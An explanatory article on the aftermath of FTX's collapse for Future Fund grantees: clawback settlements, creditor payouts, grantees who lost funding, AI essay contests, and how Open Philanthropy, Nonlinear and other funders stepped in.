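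Effective Ventures probably accounts for a large part of that total. It was a pair of charities, one American and one British, that legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. Batycka reports in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation* that the pair returned $27 million, roughly $22 million of it from the American charity. If the $70 million includes all of this, the other non-profits returned less than $1 million each on average.

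The American settlement, filed with the court as docket entry 3745, mainly covers money for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety among other things, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. The settlement seems to conflict with the report that the Centre had received none of its $14 million by November 2022, so either the Centre had received other money from FTX or that report missed some payments.

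The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, also negotiated a settlement over its FTX money. It published the outcome, which helped smaller grantees work out what the estate would accept.

Whether either organisation gave up a claim for unpaid grants depends on the wording of its release. The anonymous writer who argued in 2024 that grantees could recover money they had returned thought most agreements probably included a general release, unless they expressly made the grantee a creditor. This is a layperson's guess, but a sensible one, since an estate settling with a grantee has little reason to leave the grantee's claim against it open. A general release would have covered the Centre for Effective Altruism's claim for the unpaid $14 million, though that claim was worth little if only the foundation had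 promised the money.

Recipients of small grants often heard nothing, or heard something and then nothing more. But the Open Philanthropy lawyer knew of many with grants below $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who wrote the essay on FTX money, had received two grants totalling $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it when the fraud came out. She wanted to give the money back, but the estate did not return her calls. She planned to donate it to Feeding America, a food bank charity, if she heard nothing within another month.

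Under American bankruptcy law, the estate had two years from its bankruptcy filing, until November 2024, to bring new clawback suits. It sued Goodly on 8 November, three days before the deadline. Neither demand letters nor negotiations extended this deadline, so a grantee whom the estate had not sued by then could expect to keep the money, unless they had signed a tolling agreement, which gives the other side more time to sue. Grantees abroad had slightly less certainty, because the estate might in theory sue under local law. One recipient in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to run out, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire a local firm to recover a modest grant.

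### What an allowed claim has paid

Anyone whose claim was allowed has done well. FTX (2026) began its fourth distribution, of about $2.2 billion, on 31 March 2026. General unsecured creditors received 15% of their claims in that round, bringing their total recovery to 100%, according to SolanaFloor's *FTX Recovery Trust to Distribute $2.2B in Fourth Payout*. In July, FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution of about $900 million, to start on the 31st. Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution* reported that this would bring total recovery to 103% for general unsecured claims and 120% for the small claims in the convenience class.

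The extra 3% is interest, and creditors may receive more. At the plan's maximum rate of 9% a year, simple interest on an unpaid $100,000 would have passed $33,000 by the end of July 2026, though creditors who had already received instalments would be owed less. FTX does not appear to have announced another distribution by early December.

A valid claim for a small grant was now worth more than the grant itself. If a debtor had promised the Harvard undergraduate the $30,000 and the court had allowed a claim for it, the student would have received $36,000.

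## What happened to grantees in mid-project, and who replaced the money?

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, grantees had to find another funder, work unpaid or stop. The bankruptcy estate began paying creditors only years later, too late for anyone who needed the money for upcoming salaries or term fees. Nobody appears to have surveyed the grantees, and those who wrote publicly or spoke to journalists may not be typical.

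### Grantees who never got the money

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000, enough to cover his fees and living costs of about £45,000 a year for nearly three years. None of it had arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. After the collapse, his college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none and left on 1 February. Howcroft writes that Kettnaker had to drop out, but Kettnaker had asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, so he may have gone back. It is unclear whether he applied to any of the funders who were helping Future Fund grantees.

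The founder of Altruistic Agency, which gave free technical help to effective altruist organisations, lost his grant because the paperwork took too long. In the first half of 2022 he had fixed websites, email and security problems for about 45 organisations and individuals, which he estimated saved them at least 900 hours. A regrantor then encouraged him to ask the Future Fund for money to hire a developer and a director of operations. Before the fund could pay, he needed a legal entity, a bank account and a completed background check. He had chosen a Belgian public interest foundation, which requires a royal decree and takes longer to set up than simpler forms of charity.

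He was still waiting for the approval on 9 November, when he learned that the Future Fund had stopped paying. He did not say how much the grant was worth, but he lost both hires and the salary that would have helped him qualify for residence in Belgium. He still thought he had "dodged a bullet", because he had signed no contract and taken no money from FTX. For the same reason, he would have had almost nothing to claim in the bankruptcy.

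Some applicants were even further from being paid. Clearer Thinking was choosing projects for Future Fund money, and *Opportunities that surprised us* describes what it learned from more than 630 proposals and 37 finalists. The piece was published the week FTX collapsed, and it is unclear whether any finalist received a grant.

### Two AI contests

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 of Future Fund money for examples of tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger. In one winning entry, models were told to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the contest closed on 27 October 2022, two weeks before the bankruptcy. The organisers still had many entries to judge and would soon lose their sponsor.

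The contest's organisers ended up needing much less than $250,000. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that none of the 99 submissions met the criteria for the $100,000 grand prize or the $20,000 second prizes. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, or $55,000 in all. Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 for the contest to FAR AI, the research group that ran it, and McKenzie and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the prize. This is the clearest known case of another funder paying for something the Future Fund had promised, though it is unclear who covered the other $5,500.

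On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund launched a far more ambitious AI contest of its own, offering prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its views on AI. For example, Beckstead thought that if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. Anyone who moved that estimate below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million.

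Many people were still working on their entries, which were due on 23 December, when FTX failed. Beckstead added a note to the Future Fund's announcement saying that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. Entrants were in a weaker legal position than most grantees. The rules left every award to the fund's discretion, and entrants had agreed that FTX Philanthropy would not be liable to them for damages.

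Open Philanthropy then announced its own contest, partly so that this work would not go to waste. It warned entrants to expect different judges and less prize money, but it accepted anything they had published since the Future Fund's contest opened. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000, totaling $225,000. The Future Fund had guaranteed at least six prizes totaling $195,000. As a group, writers of good essays therefore received about as much as the Future Fund had guaranteed, but they waited until September 2023 and lost the chance of a seven-figure prize.

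### Grantees who stopped spending

AI Safety Camp is a mostly online programme in which newcomers try out AI safety research in teams. It had received its FTX money, but after the collapse the organisers froze $255,000 in case the estate demanded it back. In June 2023, it had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition, for about 150 participants, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for participants' stipends.

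The camp had asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace the frozen money. Open Philanthropy turned down the camp and at least one other organisation that helped people enter the field. Remmelt, one of the camp's organisers, thought the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which favoured university courses and selective schemes for talented young people. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the camp's chances. The poor fit is probably enough to explain the refusal, since an evaluator for two other funders had told the camp that most of its projects did not interest him much.

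A private donor gave €5,000, and five others offered $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. AI Safety Camp later said in an appeal that it would lose the $7,000 unless it raised another $21,000. It eventually raised enough for a low-budget tenth edition, and by early 2025 it was raising money for an eleventh. The organisers had budgeted $58,000 for a minimal edition, so the frozen money could have paid for four minimal editions.

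The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, set aside a much larger sum more easily. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its whole $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It had not spent most of the grant and, unlike AI Safety Camp, had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap.

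### Open Philanthropy's pause and its call for applications

Many grantees hoped that Open Philanthropy would take over from the Future Fund. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced a pause on most new "longtermist" grants, which aim to improve humanity's long-run future. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, and he expected it to last about a month.

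Karnofsky wanted time to decide how far to raise Open Philanthropy's "bar", the standard a project had to meet for funding. Without FTX, more projects would be competing for its grants. The fortune of its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had also shrunk over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, so it had less to give. It would still honour its existing commitments, protect its core grantees from serious disruption and make some urgent grants, especially small ones that were very likely to clear the new bar.

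Six days later Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. Grantees could apply if they had never received some or all of their promised money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way, such as people expecting money from an organisation that the Future Fund had promised to support.

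The call covered the same three fields as the pause, so it left out most global health work, including that of the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation. The foundation had expected several years of support from the Future Fund and was looking for other donors, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. Open Philanthropy's global health staff said they had contacted a few promising grantees themselves.

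Open Philanthropy's application form asked people to attach what they had already sent the Future Fund rather than write anything new, according to one applicant. Open Philanthropy gave priority to urgent applications that seemed very likely to succeed. It aimed to answer others by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there was no hurry, but warned that it might take longer while it decided how strong an application had to be to get funding.

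Open Philanthropy judged applications from Future Fund grantees by the same standard as any others, so a promise from the Future Fund did not entitle anyone to replacement funding. Open Philanthropy expected to reject some applications, "possibly a sizeable fraction", but said it would take into account the benefits of stability and continuity, which presumably helped borderline projects.

Open Philanthropy also invited donors to get in touch if there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000. Bastian Stern, who worked there, explained that donors could either contribute to Open Philanthropy's own effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications to them. He acknowledged that contributions to its own effort would in effect replace some of Open Philanthropy's spending. Grantees as a group therefore probably gained more when a donor took on applications directly.

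### Should other funders have honoured the promises?

Commenters under Karnofsky's announcement disagreed about how far to go in rescuing the Future Fund's projects. One proposed asking its former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about, and planning to fund those. The commenter argued that extra money should now do an unusual amount of good, because the staff had already done much of the work of judging the projects and the people and ideas were still available. Former Future Fund staff did advise Open Philanthropy, according to an email by the blogger Scott Alexander that JanB posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

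This argument is stronger for the grants that the Future Fund's staff chose themselves than for regrants, which they had checked only lightly. Another funder taking over a small AI safety regrant would mostly have been relying on one regrantor's judgement.

In his email to people who wanted to help, Alexander said he thought the rescuers also wanted to protect effective altruism's reputation as a safe place to do charity work, where somebody would at least try to help if your money disappeared. They might therefore support projects that would normally seem marginal. He called this "honorable", but warned donors who did not care about the movement's reputation that they might prefer to choose projects themselves.

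Another commenter objected that FTX's support did not prove a project was worth funding. The commenter expected money to be tight for a year or two and warned that a project Open Philanthropy rescued might never find another funder. They suggested three-month "exit grants" to help people move on to something else.

Exit grants seem a sensible compromise. The Future Fund's promises had led people to turn down jobs and make plans, and a few months' pay would cover much of what that cost them. But a promise did not make a project any better than one the Future Fund had rejected, and replacing every grant in full would have left less for other applicants with stronger projects. Exit grants suit people who can easily change direction, but three months' money would not have got Kettnaker through a four-year degree.

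How high funders should set the bar for grants also depended on how much money they expected later. One commenter argued that if effective altruism kept producing billionaires, it could afford to go on spending at the 2022 rate. That condition looks more likely to hold now than it did then. By 2026, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was describing other funders' interest in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. But even the commenter who wanted to reuse the Future Fund's judgements accepted that a large, unexpected loss of money should raise the bar somewhat.

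### Insurance against clawback

Grantees like AI Safety Camp had money they were afraid to spend. A forum user commenting on Open Philanthropy's call for applications asked whether it could promise to cover some or all such grantees if the estate demanded their grants back. The user argued that this might cost little on average and would save many people from distraction and needless caution. An employee replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such a scheme "for various reasons", but encouraged worried grantees to apply for ordinary funding.

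A commenter pointed out that insurance can attract lawsuits. If a student with no savings negligently breaks your leg, you probably won't sue, because the student can't pay. If the student is insured, you are more likely to sue and less likely to settle for a small sum. Similarly, FTX's estate would have had more reason to pursue a small charity if Open Philanthropy's money was behind the charity.

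The same commenter still thought the idea had some merit, because guaranteeing a grant costs less than replacing it unless a clawback is certain. If a grantee holds $100,000 and has a 20% chance of losing it, a replacement costs the funder $100,000, while a guarantee costs $20,000 on average. Even if the guarantee doubled the chance of a clawback, its average cost would be only $40,000, and the grantee could keep working in the meantime.

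Grantees who felt morally obliged to return money they could legally keep would have been harder to insure. The insurer would have had to decide who had such an obligation, or else let grantees be generous at its expense. The commenter suggested that the insurer might match whatever grantees gave back from their own funds.

In hindsight, guaranteeing only small grants would probably have cost little. The estate decided that the smallest grants were not worth pursuing, and a guarantee of a few thousand dollars would hardly have changed that. Guaranteeing large grants would have been much riskier. The estate pursued those first, and a wealthy guarantor would have made it harder for charities to argue in negotiations that they couldn't afford to repay.

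### How much Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career transitions by individual Future Fund grantees, a figure it last updated in March 2024. This is less than 1% of the estimated $90 million in unpaid grants, but it excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy lists separately. Those grants are hard to count because some listings, such as the one for the Inverse Scaling Prize, do not mention FTX.

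Five months after the call, a forum user asked how many grants it had led to and how much they were worth. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered, or to have published how many applications it received, what share it approved or how much it paid in total.

### Smaller and slower sources of money

Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start AI safety projects, offered help sooner than Open Philanthropy. On 13 November, Nonlinear offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each, with an application form that took under ten minutes. It had received a Future Fund grant itself, but said the emergency money would come from other sources, including its own staff and private donors.

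An intern reported that about 40 people had applied to Nonlinear's fund and that it had approved roughly ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week. The ten grants must have totaled less than $100,000, though Nonlinear may have approved more before it closed the fund and sent people to larger funders. Alexander referred donors with less than $250,000 to Nonlinear, but told them that some forum users had concerns about it. Commenters had accused Nonlinear's leaders of mistreating staff, which the leaders denied.

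The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives money, also supported Future Fund grantees, but not necessarily to replace lost grants. CEEALAR, a hotel in Blackpool that gives people free or subsidised lodging while they work on AI safety and other causes, received $224,000 from Tallinn when it had about four months' money left (CEEALAR, 2022). The Future Fund had already paid CEEALAR's $125,000 grant in May. CEEALAR was short of money because of energy bills, inflation, repairs and higher salaries, though it also worried about a clawback.

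Tallinn's grant gave the hotel enough money to run for at least another year. CEEALAR wrote in its 2024 update that it later had just over a month of funding left when an emergency grant from AISTOF, an AI safety fund, kept it open. The EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for another full year.

The Infrastructure Fund may have been less help in the first weeks after the collapse. On 6 December 2022, a forum user asked why it seemed to have stopped making grants and paying those it had already approved. Its sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, was a natural place for individual AI safety researchers to apply. Neither fund seems to have published how many Future Fund grantees it helped, and neither does Lightspeed Grants, which used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of having evaluators rank projects and letting donors choose which evaluators to trust.

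The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Its managers plan to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that uses the same ranking method and whose donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. The rest will go to the new Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals at any time.
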